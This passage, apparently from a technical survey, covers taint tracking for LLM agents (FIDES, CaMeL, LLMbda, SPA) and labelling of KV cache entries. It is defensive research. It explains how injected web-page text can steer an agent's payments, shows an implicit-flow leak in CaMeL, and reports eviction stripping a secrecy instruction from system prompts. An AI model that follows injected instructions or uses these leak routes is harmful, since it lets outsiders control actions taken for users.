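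| 3 | `memo = "Invoice: " + page` | Propagation | memo: T ⊔ U = U |
| 4 | `account = request.account` | Propagation | account: T |
| 5 | `pay(account, memo)` | Sink | account must be T, memo may be either |

The constant text on line 3 is trusted because it comes from the program. Line 4 copies from a trusted value, so the check on line 5 passes. If line 4 copied the number from `page` instead, `account` would become U and the program would stop at line 5. It would stop even if the page showed the right number, because the tracker checks only where the value came from.

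TaintCheck tracked taint for every byte of a program's memory, with four extra bytes to record where each tainted byte came from. Copied data kept its taint, and the result of an arithmetic instruction became tainted if any byte of its operands was. The monitored servers ran 1.5 to 40 times slower. Later tools slow programs much less. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs take 1.85 times as long to run with its JavaScript tracker as without it, and that the tracker detects 95.5% of 493 known vulnerabilities.

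### Missed influence and needless taint

Suppose the requester has two accounts and a programmer replaces line 4 with these two lines:

```
account = request.account_1
if "EUR" in page: account = request.account_2
```

Both account numbers come from the trusted request, so `account` gets the label T, even though the page determined which number the program used. This is an implicit flow, in which data affects a result by controlling which steps the program runs. In an explicit flow, the program copies the data or uses it in arithmetic, as on line 3.

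An implicit flow can carry much more than a choice between two accounts. A loop could compare each character of the page with the digits 0 to 9 and, at every match, append its own trusted copy of that digit. The attacker's entire account number would then be labelled T. Table lookups can have a similar effect. Under the typical policy that Schwartz and colleagues describe, a value read from memory has the label of the memory cell, whatever the label of the address. A program that uses untrusted digits as positions in a trusted table therefore gets back digits labelled T.

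Toolmakers often leave such flows out deliberately. A processor records the outcome of a comparison in condition flags, which decide whether the program takes the next branch. Newsome and Song did not track those flags because untrusted data normally influences them, since a server has to respond differently to different requests. Similarly, a rule in *Mystra* removes the taint from the yes-or-no result of testing how a text begins. These omissions are usually acceptable when the goal is to catch known kinds of exploit, but not when it is to keep untrusted data from influencing an account number, because the attacker may need only one well-placed yes-or-no result to do that.

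Schwartz and colleagues call a missed flow from a source to a sink undertainting. The opposite error, overtainting, marks a value as tainted although it does not derive from a tainted source. Programs often set a register to zero by combining it with itself in an exclusive-or, which gives zero whatever the register held before. TaintCheck avoided overtainting in this common case by recognising the instruction and clearing the taint, but it did not recognise longer instruction sequences that always produce the same result. A tracker that follows operands would likewise taint the output of the *Violet* program that always gives 0.

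Under noninterference, under-tainting is the more serious error, because it lets an attacker affect an output that the system has certified as clean. Over-tainting blocks harmless actions, and in the extreme it marks nearly everything as untrusted, so the labels no longer distinguish trusted data from untrusted data. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, a tracker that marks everything that happens after an untrusted condition misses fewer flows but also taints many values that the condition never affected.

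### The planning loop in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, applies taint tracking to an agent that works with text. The agent keeps a context, a growing list of messages that starts with the system prompt and the user's request. The software sends this list to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software calls it, adds the result to the list and sends the list to the model again.

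Every message has a label. When the model replies to a context of messages $m_1,\dots,m_n$, the reply gets the join of all their labels:

$$\ell(\text{reply}) = \ell(m_1)\sqcup \ell(m_2)\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell(m_n)$$

A tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads. Before each call, ordinary code checks the call against a policy. For actions with consequences, the basic policy requires the choice of tool and every argument to have the label T. The model takes no part in this check, so an injected instruction can't override the result.

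With these rules alone, the payment never goes through:

| Turn | What the software adds to the context | Its label | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | System prompt and request | T | T |
| 1 | The model's call to read the page | T | T |
| 2 | The page | U | U |
| 3 | The model's call to pay | U | U; the check blocks the call |

It makes no difference whether the model copied the account number correctly from the request, because it wrote the number after reading the page, and the loop cannot determine which part of the context the model used.

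FIDES therefore keeps the page away from the model. When a tool result has a higher label than the context, the software stores it in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. It does this separately for each field of the result, so trusted fields stay visible. In the example, the model sees a name such as `#read_page_0`, and the context stays at T. The model then requests a payment, writing out the account number itself and giving the variable's name as the memo. Just before the policy check, the software replaces the name with the stored text and its label. The call and the account are labeled T, and the memo is labeled U. A finer policy can require T for the call and the account and accept any label for the memo. Costa and colleagues give the same kind of rule for sending messages, which requires a trusted recipient but not trusted text.

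Copying a hidden text to another place isn't always enough. If the memo should be a summary of the page, the agent can ask a separate, quarantined model to write one. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into a new variable with the joined label, so the summary is still U. The arrangement follows Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern of 2023, which separates a model that plans from one that reads untrusted text. The planning model can also look inside a variable, but doing so raises the context to that variable's label. (FIDES can make an exception for answers restricted to a few possible values, such as yes or no.)

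### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of loop can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. They define it for secrets and assume a deterministic model. Turned around for trust, it reads as follows. Take one run of the agent and let $g$ be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Then apply the same $g$ to a second store that agrees with the first on all trusted items but may differ on the untrusted ones. The trusted items must still agree afterwards:

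$$d_1 =_T d_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; g(d_1) =_T g(d_2)$$

Checking noninterference would instead mean rerunning the agent from the beginning on the second store, and the agent might then choose different calls, with an effect $g'$. Explicit secrecy doesn't involve comparing $g$ with $g'$.

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a calendar entry if one of the latest three emails proposes a meeting. The agent creates an entry for some sets of emails and does nothing for others. Each course of action can satisfy explicit secrecy on its own, even though a stranger's email determined which one the agent took.

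Costa and colleagues stop short of noninterference because, they say, it would essentially forbid every call that might change protected data after any call that might have read data from the other side of the line. In the payment example, the agent could not pay anyone after opening a web page, even if the page were hidden in a variable. They consider explicit secrecy sufficient to stop most practical prompt injections, and note that trackers for smartphones and web browsers also settle for it.

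That judgment is reasonable for a loop in which each decision takes a model query and a tool call, since an attacker can pass on only a few choices per task. It is less reassuring for an agent that writes and runs code, which can execute thousands of branches per second.

In one of the test tasks in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The software treated the amounts and dates of transactions as trusted and hid the subject lines. The model found one amount suspiciously high and changed the password without reading any subject line. This broke no policy, but whoever sends money also chooses the amount, so an outsider could trigger the change under these labels.

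### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office suite, travel booking, a bank and the chat service Slack. They paired each task with every attack goal in its setting and used an attack that names the agent's tools. With GPT-4o as the model and the policy checks off, the attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent that reads everything directly, 21 times against FIDES, and 20 times against a defence that prompts the model at the start to discard tools it will not need. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly or that the policy allowed.

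The labels make the result somewhat favourable to the method. AgentDojo doesn't include any, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A company setting up a real agent has no list of the attacks it will face and may well miss a field that should be marked untrusted.

The checks reduced task completion more in some settings than in others. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack. A task is data-dependent if different data would require different actions, as with the calendar entry.

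| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Basic agent, checks off | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. With the stronger reasoning model o1, the difference was 16 points. The basic agent did better on travel because the policy allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so it lost nothing by reading everything, and because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

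Some of the remaining failures are intended results of the policy. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file makes the context untrusted.

### A leak through the branch not taken

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before the system reads any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks labels through it. To track some implicit flows, CaMeL also keeps a program-counter label, the join of the labels of all conditions that led to the current line. If an untrusted condition guards a payment, the payment runs under an untrusted program-counter label and the policy can block it.

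Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking and illustrated it with a program that reveals whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold. The version below has the same structure but chooses between the requester's two accounts. Let $c$ be a fact from the web page, such as whether the supplier wants euros.

```
1  second = True
2  tmp = True
3  if c:   tmp = False
4  if tmp: second = False
5  if second: pay(account_2) else: pay(account_1)
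```

| | If c is true | If c is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | Runs; tmp = False, label U | Skipped; tmp stays True, label T |
| Line 4 | Skipped; second stays True, label T | Runs; second = False, label T |
| Line 5 | Pays account 2 | Pays account 1 |

At the end, `second` has the same value as $c$ and the label T in both cases. The interpreter raises a variable's label only when it carries out an assignment. When $c$ is true, it influences `second` because the assignment on line 4 does not run, so the interpreter has no assignment to label. J. S. Fenton described the problem in 1974, and others have rediscovered it since.

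The usual fix, which Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan published in 2009, forbids a program from raising a trusted variable's label while acting on an untrusted condition. If $c$ is true, the program stops at line 3, where it would otherwise change the trusted `tmp` because of an untrusted fact. If $c$ is false, it runs to the end and pays account 1. It can no longer pay account 2, so the page controls only whether the payment happens.

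LLMbda, the agent language of Garby and colleagues, applies this rule to conversations with a model. A conversation has one label, $\ell_c$, which covers everything sent so far. Let $pc$ be the program-counter label and $n$ the label of a new message. The program may send the message only if

$$pc \sqsubseteq \ell_c, \qquad\text{and the conversation's label then becomes}\qquad \ell_c \sqcup n$$

A program may therefore send an untrusted page to the model in a trusted conversation, as long as it would have done so whatever the page contained. The conversation then becomes untrusted in every run. But the program may not send an extra message to a trusted conversation only if the page mentions euros. The conversation would then be untrusted in runs with the message and trusted in runs without it, even though the message's absence would give the model as much information about the page as its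 presence.

If the model's reply is code, the code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. To keep the main conversation trusted, a programmer can open a separate conversation for the untrusted text and discard that conversation afterwards. The answer from the separate conversation keeps its label U and never enters the main one.

FIDES ignores influence through control flow, and Garby and colleagues point out that one small change to a rule would make LLMbda do the same. The unchanged rule gives LLMbda the stronger guarantee, TIPNI, but it also stops some harmless programs.

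### LLMbda and CaMeL on the banking tasks

To find out whether an agent could still get work done under these rules, Garby and colleagues wrote one called RANDORI in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The 16 user tasks and 9 attacks make 144 pairs, and they ran each pair three times. Under the strict labels, if a plan fails after reading untrusted data, any second attempt based on that failure is untrusted as well. So RANDORI first tests its plan in an artificial bank whose data is all trusted, and runs it on the real one only if it succeeds there.

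The table shows the results for MiMo-v2.5, the only model tested with all four versions. Some totals are smaller because some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish.

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacked runs resisted |
|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 432 of 432 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 378 of 382 |
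| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |

RANDORI's plans can endorse untrusted data (declare it trusted), and CaMeL has no equivalent in this comparison. The row without endorsement is therefore the fairer match for CaMeL with its checks on. RANDORI still does better in that row, but with only 16 distinct tasks, the confidence intervals extend more than 20 points either way and overlap.

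RANDORI failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, both times with GPT-5.2 and on the same pair of user task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the labels would have blocked the payment, but also the user's task.

The high resistance rates overstate what labels contribute. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack requires a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. An agent that fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted resists those attacks without labels, so only the other 47 pairs test the tracking.

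### Changes to the propagation rule in 2026

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) assigns all labels before anything runs. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a checker goes through the plan from top to bottom. At a condition, the checker adds the condition's label to every step in both branches, since either could run. The leak in CaMeL arose from labelling only the branch that ran. SPA also lets a plan set each variable only once and doesn't let it use a variable outside the branch that set it, so nobody could write the five-line leak in SPA's language.

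Under the same attack that Costa and colleagues used, SPA reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.0%. With no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when Girrens and Wang switched on the label checks, mainly because many ordinary tasks pass outside data to a tool that requires trusted input.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a coarser rule from LIO, a Haskell library. LIO keeps one current label for the whole computation, rather than one for each variable, and this label rises with everything the program reads. An agent that needs to read an untrusted page can delegate the job to a subagent running in isolation. The subagent's label rises, its answer comes back sealed, and the main agent's label doesn't change. Unlike the quarantined model in FIDES, the subagent may use tools, since its raised label restricts what it can do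 with them.

Their experiment is also a better test of labels than the standard one. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, four recent models resisted all 105 standard attacks without a policy, so those attacks no longer show whether a tracker works. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received the attacker's text, they replaced its real task with that text. Without a policy, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policy, each of the four models resisted all 735 attacks, but completed 294 to 351 of the 735 user tasks under attack, compared with 494 to 558 without it.

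*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tracks influence on choices as well as on text. An agent might take a tool's name from a trusted list but pick that tool because of something on a web page. The field then counts as attacker-influenced, even though its text is trusted. The system keeps a set of influences for each protected field and another for the call itself, covering whether it happens, when, in what order and how often. In the payment example, the page could cause the agent to pay the invoice twice without influencing the account number, so a label on the account field alone would not reveal the page's influence.

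### The model as a single step

All these systems attach labels to things that a programmer can name, such as a message, a variable, a field of a tool's result or a whole conversation. They treat the language model as a single step that takes in text and produces text. *Mystra* calls an operation opaque if it hides some of its data flow, and many such operations need a hand-written rule to summarise how they affect taint. For a language model, that summary is the join of the labels on everything in the context. Costa and colleagues use this rule because they have no precise way to follow labels through a model, though they mention newer methods that try to identify which messages mattered. The plain join is safe whatever happens inside the model.

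This coarse rule is workable for text because the software can hide a page before the planning model reads it. In a cache handoff, agent A has already read the page, and the software can't substitute a variable name for positions 6 to 9 in the entries that A computed afterwards. The software could store the whole cache as one untrusted variable, but once agent B continues from it, everything B writes is untrusted, including the account number. The check would then block every payment, even though A computed positions 1 to 5, which contain the account number, before the page arrived.

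Santos-Grueiro also applies the cautious rule to cached text and handoffs between agents, but makes no claim about noninterference inside the transformer. Treating the transformer as opaque is only a convention. Its layers consist of additions, multiplications and a few other fixed operations, much like the instructions that TaintCheck tracked one at a time, and software that can export a KV cache can observe these operations.

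## Labelling a KV cache entry by entry

A tracker that treats the model as a single step has to label agent A's whole cache untrusted. A tracker that follows the operations inside the model can label the entries for the system prompt and the request as trusted, and those from the web page onwards as untrusted. Only some cache operations preserve this split. Two common ways of shrinking a cache even allow the page to alter the trusted part.

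### What each entry depends on

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) points out that only attention moves information between positions in a pure transformer. Every other operation, such as a matrix multiplication or the feed-forward network, handles one position at a time. Following attention is therefore enough to find out what an entry depends on.

Write $D_i^{(\ell)}$ for the set of positions whose tokens can affect the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$. The embedding is a table lookup for one token, so $D_i^{(0)} = \{i\}$. In each layer, position $i$ adds a mixture of values from positions 1 to $i$. The layer computes those values, and the keys that set their weights, from the hidden states of the layer below. So

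$$D_i^{(\ell)} = \bigcup_{j \le i} D_j^{(\ell-1)} = \{1,\dots,i\} \qquad \text{for } \ell \ge 1$$

One layer is enough to reach every earlier position. Keys and values lag one step behind, because layer $\ell$ computes them from $h^{(\ell-1)}$ before its own attention runs. With $\lambda_j$ for the label of the token at position $j$, the label of an entry is

$$L\big(k_i^{(\ell)}, v_i^{(\ell)}\big) = \begin{cases} \lambda_i & \ell = 1 \\ \lambda_1 \sqcup \lambda_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda_i & \ell \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

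A token from outside has the label of its source. A token that the model generates has the join of the labels of all earlier tokens, because the model attended to them when generating it. A's notes are therefore untrusted even in the first layer.

| Positions | Content | Layer 1 | Layers 2–36 | Possible sources, layers 2–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | System prompt | T | T | Operator |
| 4–5 | Request, with the account number | T | T | Operator, requester |
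| 6–9 | Web page | U | U | Operator, requester, page's author |
| 10–12 | A's notes | U | U | Operator, requester, page's author |

Of the 432 entries, 180 are trusted and 252 are untrusted. The operator wrote B's instructions, which start at position 13, so their first-layer values are trusted. Their first-layer keys are trusted only if the page has a fixed length, since the model rotates each key by its position. From the second layer on, all the instructions' entries are untrusted because the instruction tokens have already attended to the page.

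The trusted labels also depend on details of the tokeniser and the hardware. A tokeniser may merge the last character of the request with the first character of the page, producing a token that depends on both. Russinovich, who needed exact boundaries around marked passages, had the software check for such merges. A different page can also change how the hardware groups its arithmetic, and so change the last few bits of a result. In one large model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, Russinovich had to run all the blocks for every token to get bit-identical results. The simplest precaution in the payment example is to save positions 1 to 5 before A opens the page.

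Labelling each entry by its own token alone would give wrong influence labels from the second layer on, and would mark B's instructions as clean. *CachePrune* (2026), a system for sharing caches between users, uses this method for secrets, sharing an entry unless its own token is marked sensitive. That may be enough for its stated guarantee, which covers only direct leakage of the sensitive tokens through side channels.

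### Rules for each cache operation

| Operation | Label of each resulting entry |
|---|---|
| Crop the cache to its first $m$ positions | Unchanged |
| Keep only later positions | Unchanged |
| Concatenate two caches | Unchanged |
| Fuse a sender's cache into the receiver's | Join of the receiver's entry and the sender's matching entry |
| Correct a reused entry with stored offsets | Join of the entry and every offset that contributes |
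| Take a latent step | Join of everything in the cache |
| Translate for another model | Join of all source entries that the translator reads |

Cropping is safe because causal attention computes early entries without the later ones. If A's software crops the cache to five positions, B gets a fully trusted cache. But the software must choose the cutting point without reading the page. If it chose between three positions and five after reading the page, the page's content would determine whether B gets the account number.

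When software keeps only later positions, their labels stay the same because the remaining entries, like A's notes, still contain what the model took from the deleted ones. Fu and colleagues exploited this effect. After they deleted the entries of some solved examples, the model still reached 62.34% accuracy using the question's remaining entries, compared with 58.42% for a model that had never read the examples.

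Concatenation copies entries without changing them, so a label rises only when the model next attends to the combined cache. However, an entry's position in the combined cache no longer determines its label. Suppose a system processes the page and the request separately and then puts the page's entries first. The request's entries are still trusted because they are a plain cache, computed from the request alone. If the model had read the page first, they would be a conditioned cache, and untrusted. The software therefore has to store a label with each entry when the model computes it. In the method of Jin and colleagues, B's system prompt gets a plain cache and stays trusted. The rotation that moves A's keys behind the prompt depends only on the prompt's length, so it adds no untrusted influence.

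The same care applies when a server reuses a passage's entries in a new context, because the entries keep the label of the context in which the model first computed them. According to *HijackKV* (2026), reused entries typically deviate from freshly computed ones by about 50% in the keys and 25% in the values, and a deviation of 20% can change the model's output. Reusing an exact prefix avoids the problem because the old and new contexts are identical up to the end of the prefix.

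Cache-to-Cache uses a trained network to compute a correction to the receiver's cache. If the network handles one position at a time, each new entry's label is the join of the labels of the two entries it combines. Positions 1 to 5 then stay trusted, because both models read the same text in the same order. The general formula also permits a network that reads a whole layer at once, which would make every position untrusted. Each layer has a gate, fixed during training, that turns the correction on or off. Where the gate is off, the receiver's entries keep their labels.

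### Offsets from earlier jobs

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *KVCOMM*, a different system from the KVComm of Shi and colleagues, reuse entries by predicting how a new context would have changed them. Their system stores plain entries for a passage and a pool of "anchors", which record how the entries of similar passages shifted in agents' real contexts. It corrects a reused key as follows, and a reused value in the same way:

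$$\hat k = k + \sum_{\psi} w_\psi\,\Delta k_\psi$$

Here $\Delta k_\psi$ is the shift recorded for anchor $\psi$. The weights $w_\psi$ come from a softmax over how close the new passage is to each anchor, so they are all positive. Therefore, if the system recorded any eligible anchor after a hostile page, the corrected entry is untrusted, even if everything in the current job is trusted. That page may have been part of another user's request.

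The system adds anchors as requests arrive and keeps up to 20 in the main experiments. It also uses the anchors to decide whether to reuse a passage, so an old page can influence both that decision and the numbers.

The corrections made answers more accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With four agents, accuracy was 68.0% with the full method and 43.1% when the system adjusted only the positions. Separate anchor pools for trusted and untrusted contexts would keep their labels from mixing, but each pool would have fewer anchors to match.

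### Latent steps and translation

At a latent step, A feeds back a hidden state computed by attending to the whole cache, so in every layer, including the first, the new position gets the join of all labels. A generated word would also be untrusted, but software could compare it with a list of permitted words and endorse it, which is impossible for a latent position because it has no word to compare.

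In a chain of agents, once the planner has read a page, everything the critic and the refiner add to the cache is untrusted, even though neither opened the page. The single-layer handoff of Zhang and colleagues is a partial exception. The receiving agent inherits entries in only one layer, $\ell^*$, and computes its own prompt's entries for that layer from the layers below, where it inherits nothing. If the operator wrote the prompt, those entries are trusted. The latent steps are still untrusted because they start from the final hidden state, which depends on the inherited entries.

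When a cache is translated for another model, its trusted entries stay trusted only if the translator works position by position. A translator that reads the whole cache to produce each entry makes every entry untrusted. Even with a position-by-position translator, the two models may tokenize the text differently. If one of the receiver's tokens covers the end of the account number and the start of the page, its entry gets the join of their labels, which is untrusted.

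### Eviction: the page decides what stays

Long caches take up a lot of memory, so many systems evict, or delete, the entries that seem least useful. An eviction policy scores each entry and keeps as many of the highest-scoring ones as fit the memory budget. Several popular policies base the score on attention. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes one method in which the most recent tokens determine which earlier positions each attention head keeps. Such compression also happens when one agent passes its cache to another, and Beheshti and Xu mention a method that keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions.

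Suppose A's software always keeps the three notes and uses their attention to choose five of the other nine positions. The invented numbers below are the average share of the notes' attention that each position receives.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After page 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
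| After page 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

After page 2, the request with the account number is gone. Every surviving entry still has the right label, and position 1 holds the same numbers in both runs. The page did not change any trusted entry, but it determined which trusted entries B received. This is an implicit flow, like the line of code that switched to the second account if the page mentioned euros.

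Losing one entry also changes how B uses the others. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention weights are shares of a single total, so when an entry disappears, the rest absorb its share. If B gives three trusted entries weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the last one disappears, the other two weights become 0.625 and 0.375. B's result can therefore depend on the page even if B attends only to entries labelled T.

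A sound tracker needs an extra label for the set of positions that remain, much as CaMeL labels the conditions that led to the current line. That label is the join of the labels on everything that affected the ranking. Computing scores without attention doesn't solve the problem by itself. Gu and colleagues trained a small network to score each entry from its own hidden state, so the scores of positions 1 to 5 are trusted. But those positions share the cache budget with the page's entries, so high scores on the page can still evict them. The system also divides the budget among attention heads according to the last query of the prefill, which depends on the whole context.

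Nobody seems to have tested whether an attacker can steer eviction in this way, but Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, show that eviction can damage some instructions more than others. They used five eviction methods on two models to compress system prompts that began with an instruction to keep the prompt secret, followed by ordinary instructions. The methods that preserved the ordinary instructions best did so by deleting more of the secrecy instruction. The models then kept following the ordinary instructions but revealed them when asked.

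Chen and colleagues improved the results by exempting chosen words from eviction, or by evicting the same proportion of every instruction. A similar fix would work for labels. If trusted positions have their own fixed budget and the software ranks them by trusted scores alone, the page can't affect which of them stay in the cache. A rule that always keeps the first few and most recent positions also doesn't depend on the page's wording, though the page's length can still determine which positions count as recent.

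### Quantisation: the page decides how the system rounds

Quantisation saves memory by storing each number with fewer bits. The software takes a group of numbers, finds the smallest and the largest, and rounds every number in the group to one of $2^b$ evenly spaced levels between them. In the notation of *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026), the offset and spacing of a group $G$ are

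$$m_G = \min_{x \in G} x, \qquad s_G = \frac{\max_{x \in G} x - m_G}{2^b - 1}$$

and the software restores a number as $\hat x = m_G + s_G \cdot \mathrm{round}\big((x - m_G)/s_G\big)$. If a group contains both trusted and untrusted entries, the untrusted ones can set the levels for all of them.

Suppose one component of the keys is stored in two bits and has the value 0.9 at position 5. The smallest value in its group is 0. If the largest value comes from the page and is 3, the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 0.9 rounds to 1. If a different page raises the largest value to 6, the levels are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and 0.9 rounds to 0. A tracker that treats compression as mere storage would keep the label T in both cases, even though the page affects the value stored at position 5.

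Whether this happens depends on the grouping. *KIVI* (2024) introduced a widely used layout that groups each component of the keys across many tokens but groups the values within a single token, so only the values keep their labels. With groups of 32 tokens, as in *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, all twelve positions of the example share a group. The harm in that system is limited because the compressed cache is used only to propose tokens, and the model checks each proposal against an uncompressed cache.

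The effect on trusted neighbours can be large. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) found that a few unusual tokens can widen the shared range enough to reduce accuracy noticeably. *KVQuant* (2024) also notes that software may have to recompute the key scales as new tokens arrive. Later text can then change how the system stores earlier entries, even though causal attention prevents it from changing their values before quantization.

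Giving each token its own scale would remedy this, but it increases the rounding error in the keys, because a few components are very large in almost every token and a scale that fits them is too coarse for the rest. In KIVI's two-bit tests, the error in the attention scores was almost five times as large with one scale per token. Newer hardware may require per-token scales anyway. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) describes four-bit formats in which a scale covers only 16 or 32 components of a single token, and it reduces the error by spreading the large components out before rounding.

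A system can also keep KIVI's layout and end a group wherever the text changes from trusted to untrusted. This fits existing designs fairly well, since they already hold the newest tokens at full precision until they fill a group, as *OScaR* (2026) explains. The software would have to leave the last trusted group incomplete or store it uncompressed.

### Why almost everything becomes untrusted

The case that labels are nearly useless for a transformer has three premises:

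1. At each position, attention reads every earlier position.
2. The softmax gives each of them a weight above zero.
3. A sound label must be correct for every text that an attacker could write.

Together, the three premises imply that everything the model computes after the first untrusted token is untrusted, except the first-layer entries of trusted tokens. Without the first premise, some later positions might never receive anything from the page. Without the second, the model could read the page and give it no weight. Without the third, a tracker could treat the page as harmless just because the tested pages had negligible influence.

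In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) call the outcome "taint explosion" and propose measuring influence in bits instead. Engineers can also deliberately make the first premise false, as Russinovich did, by blocking attention from the rest of the text to the untrusted passage. In an unmodified model, the most likely exception is sliding-window attention, where each layer attends only a limited distance back.

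*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 32 layers and an attention window of 4,096 tokens. Information can move forward by one window per layer, so the output can depend on text up to $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ positions back. A cache entry in layer $\ell$ is computed before that layer's attention, so it can depend on text up to $(\ell-1) \times 4{,}096$ positions back. In layer 3 that is 8,192 positions, the full context length listed for the model. The model overwrites cache entries once they leave the window, so the page's own entries eventually disappear, but the remaining entries can still depend on the page's text.

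A label can return to T under this rule if enough trusted text follows the page. In practice, though, every word the agent generates while the page is within reach is untrusted and restarts the count of trusted text.

Measured reach is much shorter. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked the same Mistral model to repeat it. The model succeeded in all 72 trials with the number within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 with the number 4,098 or more tokens away. With the same weights but the window switched off, the model found the number at every tested position in texts of about 8,000 tokens, so the window caused the failures. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* attributes the short reach to information being diluted as it passes from layer to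 layer, which keeps the effective reach close to one window however many layers there are.

These results show that the model can't copy a number from beyond the window, but distant text may still affect its output. An attacker may only need to change which of two accounts the model chooses, which takes far less information than five digits. A tracker that reset its labels after 4,096 tokens would rely on the model's failure to retrieve ordinary text, and the third premise rules out relying on that.

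The second premise also has exceptions. Extremely small weights round to zero, and some models use sparse attention, which picks a limited number of entries for each query and ignores the rest. But whether a weight rounds to zero depends on the untrusted key itself, and a sparse model has to compare the scores of untrusted and trusted entries before it can ignore any. The attacker's text therefore still influences which entries the model uses, as it does in eviction.

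### The objection that most dependencies are tiny

A tracker that counts every attention weight labels the cache entries accurately, even though most of the weights are close to zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different texts give different hidden states at the last position. The proof assumes smooth components, random initial weights and ordinary gradient training. Every position is the last one of the text up to that point, so the result applies throughout the cache.

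They also looked for exceptions in six trained models. Among 100,000 texts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same state. The threshold for calling two states equal was 0.000001, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. In a separate test on the small model GPT-2, they recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states of one layer. So when the page changes, the states after it also change, and they normally retain enough detail to identify the page.

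Coarse rounding weakens this result. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found that near-identical states became much more common in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when its internal values were rounded to four bits, especially in the last third of the layers. Nikolaou and colleagues, however, found no collisions when they rounded the model's weights instead. For a label to be sound, rounding would have to erase the difference between every pair of pages, not just many of them.

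The labels on the output are the excessive ones. Noninterference requires the account number to stay the same, and many hidden states lead to the same digits. With greedy decoding, B may well produce the right number whatever the page contains. Syntactic tracking would still label that number U, because the label depends on which entries B reads, regardless of whether they change the result. The objection is weaker with sampling. A different hidden state normally changes the probabilities at least slightly, so strict probabilistic noninterference fails too, though perhaps by too little to matter.

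A tracker could ignore influences below some threshold, but it would need a limit on influence that holds even for text an attacker has optimised to have a large effect. Small weights on ordinary pages don't establish such a limit.

### Where the untrusted text stands

Labels pass only forwards, so the order of the context determines how much of the cache stays clean. The table rearranges the example's twelve positions, assuming that the model reads them in the order shown.

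| Order | Positions trusted in every layer |
|---|---|
| Page, system prompt, request, notes | 0 |
| System prompt, page, request, notes | 3 |
| System prompt, request, page, notes | 5 |
| System prompt, request, notes, page | 8 |

In the second row, the request comes after the page, so the account number's entries are untrusted from the second layer on, even though the requester typed the number. In the last row, A writes its notes before it opens the page, so they can contain a plan for the payment but nothing about what the invoice is for.

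If B attends to all twelve positions, the account number it writes is untrusted, whatever the order. Putting trusted text first only makes the trusted prefix longer. The software can crop the cache to that prefix and hand it over without recomputing it.

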